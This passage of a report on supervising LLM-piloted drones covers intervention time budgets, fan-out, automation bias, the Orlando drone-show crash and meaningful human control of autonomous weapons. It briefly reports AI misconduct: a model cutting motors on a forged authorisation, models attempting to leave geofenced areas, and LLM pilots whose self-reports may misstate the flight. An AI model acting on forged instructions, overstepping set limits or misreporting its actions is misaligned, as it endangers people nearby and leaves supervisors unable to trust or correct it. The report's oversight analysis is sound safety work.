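The stopping-distance formula for an automatic monitor, *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), also applies to a person. At a speed *v* of 10 metres a second, the drone covers 75 metres during the delay *t* of 7.5 seconds. If it then brakes at a deceleration *a* of 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 17 metres. It stops after about 92 metres, which is 32 metres beyond the boundary.

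To stop in time, the drone would have to start braking 17 metres before the boundary, which it reaches after 4.3 seconds. That is the whole budget, and the supervisor needs 7.5 seconds. Lower speeds help a great deal:

| Speed | Time budget | Distance needed with a 7.5 s delay | Stops before the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 29.7 s | 16 m | Yes |
| 5 m/s | 11.2 s | 42 m | Yes |
| 6.9 m/s | 7.5 s | 60 m | Only just |
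| 10 m/s | 4.3 s | 92 m | No |

For a boundary at distance *d*, the highest safe speed is √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*, which gives 6.9 metres a second here, with no margin for error. If the drone's reported position could be wrong by 5 metres, the supervisor can count on only 55 metres, and the highest safe speed falls to 6.4 metres a second.

If the supervisor has too little time to intervene, the operator can slow the drone down, keep it further from the boundary or give the supervisor an earlier warning. Each command reaches the safety server before the drone moves, so an alert about a wrong target comes earlier than an alert about a wrong position. For this hazard, the operator can also rely on an automatic monitor to stop the drone and leave the supervisor to decide what the drone does next. A monitor that starts braking within half a second needs only 22 metres to stop a drone flying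 at 10 metres a second.

### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

The delays in the equipment are easy to measure, but they matter much less than the supervisor's 5.5 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke measured the times for a position request and for a command with its answer, which together take between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds. If that range replaces the one second assumed for display and link, the total delay is between 6.8 seconds, which gives a highest safe speed of 7.5 metres a second, and 8.1 seconds, which gives 6.5 metres a second.

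Measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come mostly from driving. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, with results ranging from 0.7 to almost 20. If the supervisor needed 2.7 seconds instead of 5.5, the highest safe speed would be 9.5 metres a second, but at 20 seconds it would be 2.7 metres a second. Someone watching four drones on a screen will probably be slower than the average driver, who sits in one vehicle facing the road and, in many such studies, is alerted by an alarm when it is time to take over.

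The solar-farm company therefore needs its own figures. It can introduce faults at random moments in simulator drills and record the time from the first reading that shows the fault until the autopilot accepts the hold. It should plan for slow responses, because a supervisor who is fast enough on average may still be too late half the time. Finding the time that 95% of responses would meet takes many drills. After 20 drills, there is still a 36% chance that all of them were faster than that time, and it takes 59 to bring the chance below 5%.

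The company should also allow a margin for error in simulator results, because Ludwig and colleagues report that their operator behaved differently under the pressure of real flights than in simulation. For the same reason, it should repeat some of the drills with a real drone in a safe area.

The aircraft's own response can take longer than any other part of an intervention. The AAIB investigated a flight in which one drone in a swarm of 540 climbed out of formation to 196 metres. The flying area was about 50 metres across, with a further 60 metres kept clear of people on every side. The motors cut out automatically, with no human delay, when the drone left its geofence, but the drone still came down in a hedge 50 metres beyond the clear area. A fall from 196 metres takes more than six seconds, even without air resistance.

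A braking formula would not have helped in that case. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. The drone applied thrust to correct a descent that was not happening. A hold order depends on the same estimates, so it might not have stopped the climb. Anyone who sets a time budget should state which faults they assume the aircraft does not have.

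### What the language model adds to the delay

A stop order sent through the model has to wait for the model's next decision. At the median decision times in the DroneServer study, 0.65 to 3.05 seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel another 6.5 to 30 metres. With the small models on a laptop, it would travel 145 to 353 metres. Half of the decisions took longer than these medians, so an operator who has to include the model in a time budget should use its slow decision times, measured with the same model version, host and conversation length as in the real flight.

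A direct hold order avoids this delay, but the supervisor may also be relying on the model to correct its own mistakes. The model receives no new information about the flight between decisions. If it decides every three seconds and the drone flies at 5 metres a second, it can check the position only once every 15 metres, and only if it requests telemetry each time. Ramos Silva and Burke describe language models as poor at sustained monitoring because they request telemetry too rarely. A model's statement that it will watch the boundary is therefore no reason to shorten any delay in the budget.

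The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable whatever the network delay, and Ramos Silva and Burke also argue that this makes a delay of hundreds of milliseconds, or even seconds, acceptable. But a stable drone can still cross a boundary, as the one in the example does. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the drone's speed and its distance from the nearest thing it must not reach.

When asked to hover for ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of that time in only 26 of 110 hovers. This matters wherever a plan gives the supervisor time to object. Suppose the company asks the model to pause for ten seconds at the end of each row so that the supervisor can check the next one. A supervisor who needs 7.5 seconds would have less than a second to spare at the median hold of 8.3 seconds, and with many of the shorter holds the drone would move on before the check was finished. The pause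 therefore needs an ordinary software timer, as a veto countdown does.

### From one drone to several

*Fan-out* is the number of aircraft one person can supervise before some are neglected. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

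Suppose a drone can work alone for 300 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (its interaction time). It occupies the supervisor for 30 seconds in every 330, or one eleventh of the time, so the supervisor can in theory look after eleven such drones. In general, this number, called the fan-out, is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one.

The supervisor of eleven drones would never have a free moment, and each drone would have to need help exactly when the supervisor finished with the previous one. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the aircraft's waiting time to the interaction time before the division. A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, because the supervisor needs a moment to recall what this drone was doing, or because nobody has noticed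 that it needs help.

With an LLM pilot, the supervisor also has to check the model's self-reports against the server's record. Even a short check has a large effect:

| What the supervisor's time includes | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s of interaction | 300/30 + 1 | 11 |
| The same, with 20 s of waiting | 300/50 + 1 | 7 |
| The same, with 15 s to verify each self-report | 300/65 + 1 | 5.6, so five drones |

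If the server makes the comparison and shows only the mismatches, the supervisor saves most of those 15 seconds. This may let one person supervise more additional drones than a better model would.

Cummings and Mitchell applied their version of the model to a simulation of several similar UAVs. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator reduced the number of aircraft that one person was predicted to be able to supervise by up to 67%. Most of this waiting occurred because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention. Even when the operator only had to veto actions, the predicted number fell by 36%. When aircraft send fewer requests, the supervisor has less work but also fewer occasions to check each aircraft.

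Experiments with people give similar results. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were clearly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Performance also dropped once people were busy more than about 70% of the time, which suggests a workload limit that is useful elsewhere. Under that limit, the supervisor in the first row of the table could manage seven drones instead of eleven. The figures of 8 and 12 don't apply to drones whose pilot may misreport the flight, because missiles that fly themselves and need only a new target are easier to supervise.

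Regulators have approved much larger numbers of drones per pilot. In Orlando in December 2024, one remote pilot in command flew a show of 500 drones under an FAA waiver. The FAA has also let delivery companies assign many drones to one pilot, on routes that conventional software plans and flies. Each approval shows only what the FAA accepted for one operator, with one kind of aircraft and one set of automatic responses. In a drone show, a computer fixes every path beforehand and the pilot normally sends orders to the whole fleet, so the pilot does not supervise 500 separate decisions. Supervising even four drones that each choose their next step can take more attention than supervising such a show.

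The COLA trials, which are much closer to what the solar-farm company plans, used three safety pilots and an operator for three aircraft. That was sensible for a first trial, but it means the flights provide no evidence that one person can supervise three aircraft.

### When several drones need help at once

Fan-out measures how much work a supervisor can get through, not whether each drone gets help before its deadline. If eleven drones each need 30 seconds of attention in every 330 seconds, at random and independently, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With four drones, this happens about 4% of the time.

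Real faults are often correlated. The solar farm's four drones fly in the same wind, use the same model, and may depend on the same provider account. If someone uploads a faulty map, all four copies of the model may misread it in the same way within seconds.

Suppose all four drones then turn towards the access road, each 40 metres from it and flying at 3 metres a second. A drone needs 1.5 metres to brake at that speed, so each hold must take effect within 12.8 seconds. The first hold takes effect after 7.5 seconds, and every further one takes another 5 seconds because the supervisor has to select the next drone and press its button.

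| Drone | Hold takes effect after | Distance flown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 s | 24 m | Stops before the road |
| 2 | 12.5 s | 39 m | Stops before the road |
| 3 | 17.5 s | 54 m | Crosses the road |
| 4 | 22.5 s | 69 m | Crosses the road |

The fan-out calculation showed that four drones were well within this supervisor's capacity. A single button that orders all four to hold would stop each one after 24 metres. The company should fit this button and check that its order goes straight to the autopilots. It should also test what happens when one drone does not respond, since the supervisor may otherwise assume all four have stopped.

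An operator should therefore accept a number of drones only if the supervisor has enough attention for them on average and enough time to intervene in the worst reasonably likely combination of faults. For the solar farm, the second test sets the limit. Without the common hold button, the supervisor could safely fly only two drones near the road at once.

### Complacency, automation bias and lost skill

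Supervisors take longer to notice a problem after weeks without one, which lengthens the noticing time in the budget. *Complacency* means checking a system too little because it usually works. *Automation bias* means letting the system's output replace one's own checks. It leads people to miss a fault because no warning appeared, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to notice any fault the system missed. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system kept changing in reliability. The difference disappeared when watching the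 gauges was the only task.

That last result matters for staffing because a supervisor who also answers the client's calls and writes the inspection report is working in the conditions where people miss failures. Complacency therefore depends at least partly on how the company arranges the work, and telling the supervisor to concentrate will not solve it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computer aid in a simulated flight task with students who had only their instruments. Students without the aid responded to about 97% of the events that mattered, while students with it responded to about 59% of the events it didn't flag. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could see instruments that were always right.

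These were laboratory tasks with volunteers who had little at stake, and professional supervisors may do better. But frequent failures should have kept the volunteers alert, as in the transparency experiments. An operator therefore has no good reason to expect the same percentages from its own supervisor, whose detection rate has to come from drills.

A supervisor may also fail to act despite having a warning and a working control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a case in which a pilot flew a drone close to a balloon. The drone remained connected and controllable throughout. Its app repeatedly indicated that the tracking function was losing its subject and that obstacle avoidance had started, but the pilot kept flying near the balloon. The NTSB's account points to insufficient flying skill and a lack of coordination with the balloon's pilot, not to complacency.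 The case shows that a supervisor has to know in advance what to do when a particular warning appears.

People also lose skills they seldom use. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Most could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. Drone supervisors should therefore practise working out which way the drone is facing when the video fails, and deciding whether a hold will work when the position fix is poor, as well as flying with the sticks.

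During ordinary work, the company can have the supervisor and deputy swap places every half hour. That interval is reasonable because in Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people who watched a dial for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Once a day, the training software can show a false completion or a wrong target on a simulated fifth drone, so that finding faults remains a normal part of the job. It should never fake a fault on a drone that is really flying, because the supervisor might respond with a real order.

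### A procedure for the first minutes

Once something has gone wrong, the supervisor should not have to decide what to do in which order. A procedure for the solar farm could have six steps:

1. Make the aircraft safe. Usually this means a hold, sent straight to the autopilot, and if more than one drone is behaving oddly, a hold for all of them. If a hold is the wrong choice, as with a failing position fix, the supervisor lands the drone or takes manual control.
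2. Take control. The supervisor blocks the model's commands and says aloud who is flying, and checks that the screen agrees.
3. Tell others. The deputy takes over the remaining drones, and anyone near the aircraft moves away. If a drone may leave the site, the deputy calls air traffic control.
4. Diagnose. The supervisor compares the active target with the approved plan, then checks position, battery and recent commands. The model's explanation comes last.
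5. Resume or land. The flight continues only if the supervisor knows the cause and has removed it. Otherwise the drone comes home by the agreed route without the model.
6. Preserve the logs. Before anyone restarts a program, the company copies the telemetry, the server's log, the complete messages to and from the model, and the exact model version and settings.

The one exception to this order is when a drone is falling or heading for people. A shouted warning then comes first, because a person on the ground can step aside faster than the supervisor can regain control. The battery also limits how long the fourth step can take. A drone with five minutes of charge left cannot hover for four minutes while two people discuss the log, so the supervisor should set a landing time as soon as the hold takes effect.

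### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off, some of the 500 drones collided. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. The drones followed preset paths, with no language model making decisions, but the accident is a good test of the procedure because a single pilot faced many faults at once.

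Before takeoff, about five drones did not accept their launch data, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime. They restarted the whole fleet, removed two drones that still showed faults and began the countdown. But the file with the final flight paths had not reached the drones.

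The final report followed in September 2026. As WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises it, the centre of the show was about 5 metres out of place and the heading was about 7 degrees off, which brought the flying area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When someone adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The pilot's laptop also still had a geofence buffer of 5 metres, which Sky Elements had reduced to 1 metre twelve days earlier. The larger buffer left less room between the fence and the audience. The company had no formal process for a second person to check any of this.

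The NTSB found that the probable cause was the remote pilot's failure to centre the show over the drones' launch point.

The first visible sign of trouble in the air came at lift-off, when the layers of drones rose unevenly. The drones then moved towards their first picture and collided. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), so the pilot had less than a minute after lift-off to intervene. The drone climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and came down after an impact, reaching 66 miles an hour before it crossed the geofence. At that speed, about 30 metres a second, a drone covers 5 metres in 0.17 seconds. No supervisor could have acted in the time the drone took to get from the fence to the crowd, and a damaged drone might not have obeyed an order.

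A hold for the whole fleet might have helped only in the short interval between the uneven lift-off and the first collisions, and the pilot would have needed a single tested button to trigger it. He told investigators that pausing the show and recovering the drones took several steps, and that with so many flight paths in the air he judged it safest to let the remaining drones continue. Those drones finished the show and landed without further incident.

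That outcome doesn't show whether he was right. A sudden pause could have caused more collisions, as he feared. But the remaining drones performed closer to the audience than planned, before anyone knew why the others had fallen. Under the fifth step of the procedure, they should not have continued. The procedure was written for four quadcopters and assumes that stopping is safe, which may not have been true at Orlando. An operator of a dense formation needs to work out beforehand, for each phase of the flight, whether it is safer to pause, spread out, land or carry on.

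Taking control would have been harder still. One person could not have flown the lost drones by hand, whether there were 43, as FOX 35 Orlando reports, or about 48, the total of recovered and missing drones in the preliminary report. Telling others would have been more useful, if someone other than the pilot had been ready to warn the crowd as soon as the layers rose unevenly. Even then, there would have been less than a minute to move families away from the lakeside in the dark.

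The best chance to intervene came during the five minutes before the show, when a delay would only have meant a late start. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows in three years, later said that another five to ten minutes and one more pass through his checklist might have changed the outcome. The procedure for the solar farm should therefore also apply on the ground. If a drone rejects its data or the crew restarts the fleet, the launch should wait until someone has repeated the checks from the beginning, including position, heading and fence.

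Sky Elements has since made changes of this kind, and now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, independent verification of show settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence in 2025 for several safety violations during the show.

Each drone recorded its flight on a memory card, and these logs survived fairly well. The NTSB's laboratory received the cards of about 42 damaged drones, and the police recovered another drone. Five others are thought to be in the lake with their cards. An operator of LLM-piloted drones should send a copy of the telemetry to the ground during the flight, because the cards most likely to be lost are those of the drones that failed.

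## Judging whether the control is meaningful

Even if the solar-farm company gives its supervisor final authority, a stop button, a clear display and enough time, a court may still ask after an accident whether the supervisor controlled the drones or only watched them. The standard of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about weapons, addresses this question.

### Where the standard comes from

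Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which asked the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" rules out cases where a person takes part without deciding anything, such as a soldier who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. In a memorandum to diplomats later that year, Article 36 called for enough information about the target and its surroundings, a deliberate human act to start the attack, and people who have to answer for the result.

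In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) compared this demand with weapons that armed forces already use. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had only a rough idea of what their bombs would hit, so much of past warfare would fail a standard of perfect knowledge, whether or not the weapons were autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful; and proper design, testing and training make their control effective. None of these explicitly requires that anyone can call the weapon back, so an armed force could meet all three before launch.

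The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended the idea beyond weapons with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

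If a maintenance crew walks into row 7, the company has a reason to keep its drones away from that row. The tracking condition is met if the drones stay away, whether because the model notices the crew, the server applies a rule or the supervisor orders a hold. The condition therefore applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Having a supervisor ready to press the stop button is not enough to meet it if nothing tells the supervisor about the crew.

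An LLM pilot looks promising by the tracking condition because people can give it reasons in words. No ordinary autopilot can act on "keep away from anyone having lunch". But an LLM pilot can also act on reasons from the wrong people, as Grok 4.20 did when it cut the motors in response to a forged authorisation. The tracking condition therefore also requires a rule for whose reasons count, which for the solar farm is the company's authority table.

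### Four properties, applied to an LLM pilot

Engineers can't build a philosophical condition directly, so *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) derives four properties that a design team can work towards.

The first is an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which the system may operate, with boundaries that it stays within. An LLM pilot makes this harder because it will attempt almost anything someone can describe. An instruction such as "Follow the man by the fence and see where he goes" may comply with every limit on height, speed and position. The solar-farm company therefore has to list the permitted tasks as well as these limits, and decide what the drone does when a request isn't clearly on the list, where the obvious choice is to hold position and ask.

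The second property is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other. The two definitions of arrival in the DroneServer study were a mismatch of this kind. With an LLM pilot, such mismatches can also go unnoticed in ordinary words such as "finished", "near the road" and "windy", which have no fixed value until somebody sets one.

Under the third, a person's responsibility has to match their ability and authority to control the system. If the operations manager sets a cruising speed that leaves the supervisor too little time to order a hold before the drone reaches a boundary, the supervisor cannot fairly be held responsible for a crossing, even if their job description assigns them that responsibility.

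The fourth property is an explicit link between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A login connects a command to an account, but the person using the account must also have known what they were approving. The link is weaker when one model directs others. A supervisor who approves "inspect the east side" may not know that a commander agent divided it into four orders, one of which sends a drone across the road.

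### Controlling what nobody can explain

Nobody can fully explain why a large language model turned a drone one way rather than another, and the explanation it generates may not match what produced the decision. If control requires a full explanation of such decisions, nobody seems to control an LLM pilot.

A supervisor who cannot explain why drone 2 turned east can put it on hold, but doesn't know whether it will turn east again after its release. The only control they have left is to stop the aircraft. Understanding also matters under the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands what the system can do.

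By contrast, London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that, in medicine, careful evidence of accuracy and reliability should count for more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A drone operator who relies on limits can make the same argument. In the geofence trials, the server stopped every attempt by the models to leave the permitted area, and nobody had to understand what caused those attempts.

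London's argument depends on later use resembling the trials. Aspirin doesn't change from year to year, but a provider can revise a cloud-hosted model between two flights, and supervisors can give it instructions that no tester tried. Limits, on the other hand, protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw, and a wrong limit can trap the aircraft, as GLM-4.7-Flash's own geofence did.

For stopping a drone, reliable limits and a hold that works independently of the model matter more than any explanation of the model's behavior. The supervisor needs to understand the model when deciding whether to release the drone, correct it or take the model off the job. That mostly means being able to predict what the model will do, including what will make it go wrong, which doesn't require a theory of how it works internally.

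Legibility lets the supervisor see where the drone is going in time to redirect it instead of only halting it. The company can test whether its supervisors understand the model this well by showing them recorded situations, asking what the model will do next and comparing their answers with replays in the simulator. If they predict no better than someone who has never worked with the model, their confidence in it has no basis.

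### What US policy requires

Armed forces face the same question when a wrong decision can kill. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires both these weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected, to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

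"Appropriate" supervision can mean a great deal of supervision for one weapon and very little for another. It does not require a person in the loop for every shot, although many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask for further input.

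The directive's requirements for the operator interface are similar to those for a civil drone's display. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements apply only to weapons, so an unarmed reconnaissance drone flown by a language model falls outside the directive, even if people later choose targets from its pictures.

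American diplomats have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". They argue that a soldier can steer a weapon by hand and judge badly, while a weapon that guides itself may carry out a commander's decision more precisely than the soldier could. This is a fair argument against equating control with manual steering, but it is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracking condition also requires that the weapon do what people have good reason to want.

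*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department, now called the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That put the deadline in early September. The order alone isn't evidence that the directive has been updated, or of what any new text requires, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording would need to check whether it still applies. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

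Meanwhile the department is building up the forces that the directive governs. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. He argued that war is changing faster than the procedures that support it.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

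The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants more than an appropriate level of human judgment. Since 2021 it has called for binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces may use them. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

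Its main argument is that the law requires judgments about particular circumstances. A commander must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The UN human rights office adds that such weapons could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

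The states opposed to a new treaty argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, that better targeting could spare civilians, and that a ban would bind only those who obey it. They also have a military reason to oppose one, because jamming cannot cut off a drone that needs no link. None of these points resolves the ICRC's difficulty, since a more accurate weapon can still hit the wrong target, but they explain why states with advanced forces do not want to give up the option.

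States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text. The United States and Russia had pressed for late changes, including to the part on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen, who speaks for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, complained to Reuters that these last-minute changes had greatly weakened the result of three years' work. The text kept a central point, that complying with the laws of war requires human judgment and control.

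The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It did not authorize them to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed treaty negotiations but failed to get consensus.

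Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC saw it as a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution a month earlier. Both descriptions are accurate, because the states have agreed to write something, but any one of the 128 can still prevent it from becoming law.

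As of 2026, no treaty defines meaningful human control. The existing laws of war still apply in full to supervisors and officers, as does any national policy their armed force has adopted.

### A drone that chose its target in Sweden

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* described the flight that September. The flight was part of a programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, with AI supplied by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. A small computer-vision model recognised the objects, and no language model was involved.

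People still set the mission's parameters, someone pressed a button to start it, and a pilot with a continuous connection stood by but never intervened. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

TechRadar's headline adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people, but the article mentions only parameters. The first-hand account, a short entry in Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, describes onboard logic that selects targets from "mission requirements" and live data, and doesn't mention a map. BAE's release on the event leaves out the strike, as TechRadar notes. The general arrangement is therefore not in doubt, but it is uncertain whether there was a map and exactly what it contained.

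Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the ranking more fully, though it seems to describe a separate demonstration with another aircraft. The software scores every detected object with a weighted formula, updates the list continuously and forwards the object with the highest score. If a more valuable target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

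Suppose each target's score were its value multiplied by the software's confidence in identifying it. A commander gives radar vehicles a value of 5 and command vehicles a value of 4. The drone detects a radar vehicle with 60% confidence and a command vehicle with 90%. The scores are 3.0 and 3.6, so it attacks the command vehicle. The commander ranked radars first, but chose only the values and not the target. A civilian beside the vehicle would not lower its score unless someone had built that into the formula, and Scaleout mentions no such factor in its account.

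Whether people can exercise enough control before take-off depends on how much the facts behind their decision can change before the strike. On a closed range, those facts can hardly change. The organisers could know that every vehicle was a legitimate target and that nobody would drive in, so their decisions before take-off covered everything that mattered, and the standby pilot was there to handle anything else.

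A car on a public road at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than four kilometres in the same 320 seconds, so an area that was clear at launch may contain a family when the drone strikes. Soldiers may also have surrendered by then. The person who set the parameters five minutes earlier could not take these changes into account, and without a link to the drone, nobody else can either.

Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar emitters whose location nobody knew at launch, but military radars are a narrow class of target and few civilian objects resemble them. People can control more before launch when the target is of this kind, the area is small, the time is short and no civilians are present. These are roughly the limits the ICRC wants.

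In July 2026, a Russian drone struck near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian commanders and investigators believe that people sent the drone to the general area and that it then selected its own target, probably propane tanks. This account comes from one side in a war and is based on wreckage. If it is right, people still exercised control beforehand, by choosing a place full of civilians and a weapon that could not take them into account.

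### Blame without control

A supervisor's presence alone can weaken the standard for meaningful control. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing the blame and protecting the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

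One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice at taking over from it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on what people can do. Green argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

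Defenders of human oversight can answer that operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for inadequate safety management, including weak protection against complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Both sides can use this case, because the driver could have been watching the road but the company had designed a job in which people predictably stop watching.

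Holding one party responsible also does not excuse the others. The supervisor, the operator and the manufacturer can each be responsible for different failures in the same accident. At Orlando, the pilot had minutes before launch to find that the show was off-centre, so it is fair to hold him responsible for that check. He should not be blamed for failing to stop the drone between the fence and the crowd, or for the company's decision not to have a second checker.

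Another reply is that human intervention sometimes works. Somebody had to bring back the COLA aircraft that never began its return. Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet for flying than for many government decisions. A tester can put a drone on the wrong course and see within seconds whether the supervisor stops it, while a judge who follows bad advice on bail may never learn that it was bad.

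These replies leave one part of the criticism standing, which is that a supervisor's presence is not evidence of control. An operator who relies on that presence without testing whether the supervisor can intervene has only provided someone to blame if something goes wrong.

### What the logs have to show

To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know what each person could have known and done, but telemetry alone shows only what the aircraft did.

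| Question after an accident | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who made the decision? | Approvals with name and time; who set each limit; who was in command |
| What could the supervisor know? | What the screen displayed, including alerts and the age of each reading |
| Could they have acted in time? | First abnormal reading, alert, button press and the autopilot's response, on one clock |
| What did the model do? | Every message and function call; model version, host and settings |
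| What did the organisation know? | Test results, earlier faults, staffing, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| Has anyone altered the record? | Protected copies outside the aircraft and outside the model's reach |

For the drone that flew towards a boundary too fast for its supervisor to stop it, a log showing only an immediate alert and a hold 7.5 seconds later would suggest that the supervisor was slow. If the log also showed that only 4.3 seconds were available, and who chose the speed, a reviewer could see that the mistake was in the planning. The clocks on the control station and the autopilot also have to agree, because a two-second difference could reverse the conclusion in a close case.

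DroneServer's log covers the commands and refusals well, but it cannot show what was on the supervisor's screen, so the control software needs to record that separately. The file should include the model's explanation because the supervisor read it and may have been influenced by it, but the explanation does not prove why the aircraft turned.

A military drone that destroys itself in an attack also destroys the record it carries. Scaleout's system stores the class, confidence and time of each detection on board and shares them when it has a link, but jamming may prevent it from ever getting one. Scaleout also describes retraining models on data from the field and sending updates to whole swarms without manual work, so an officer may authorise an attack using a version that nobody has tested. Scaleout's version history can show afterwards which version flew, but the officer needs to know that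 before the attack.

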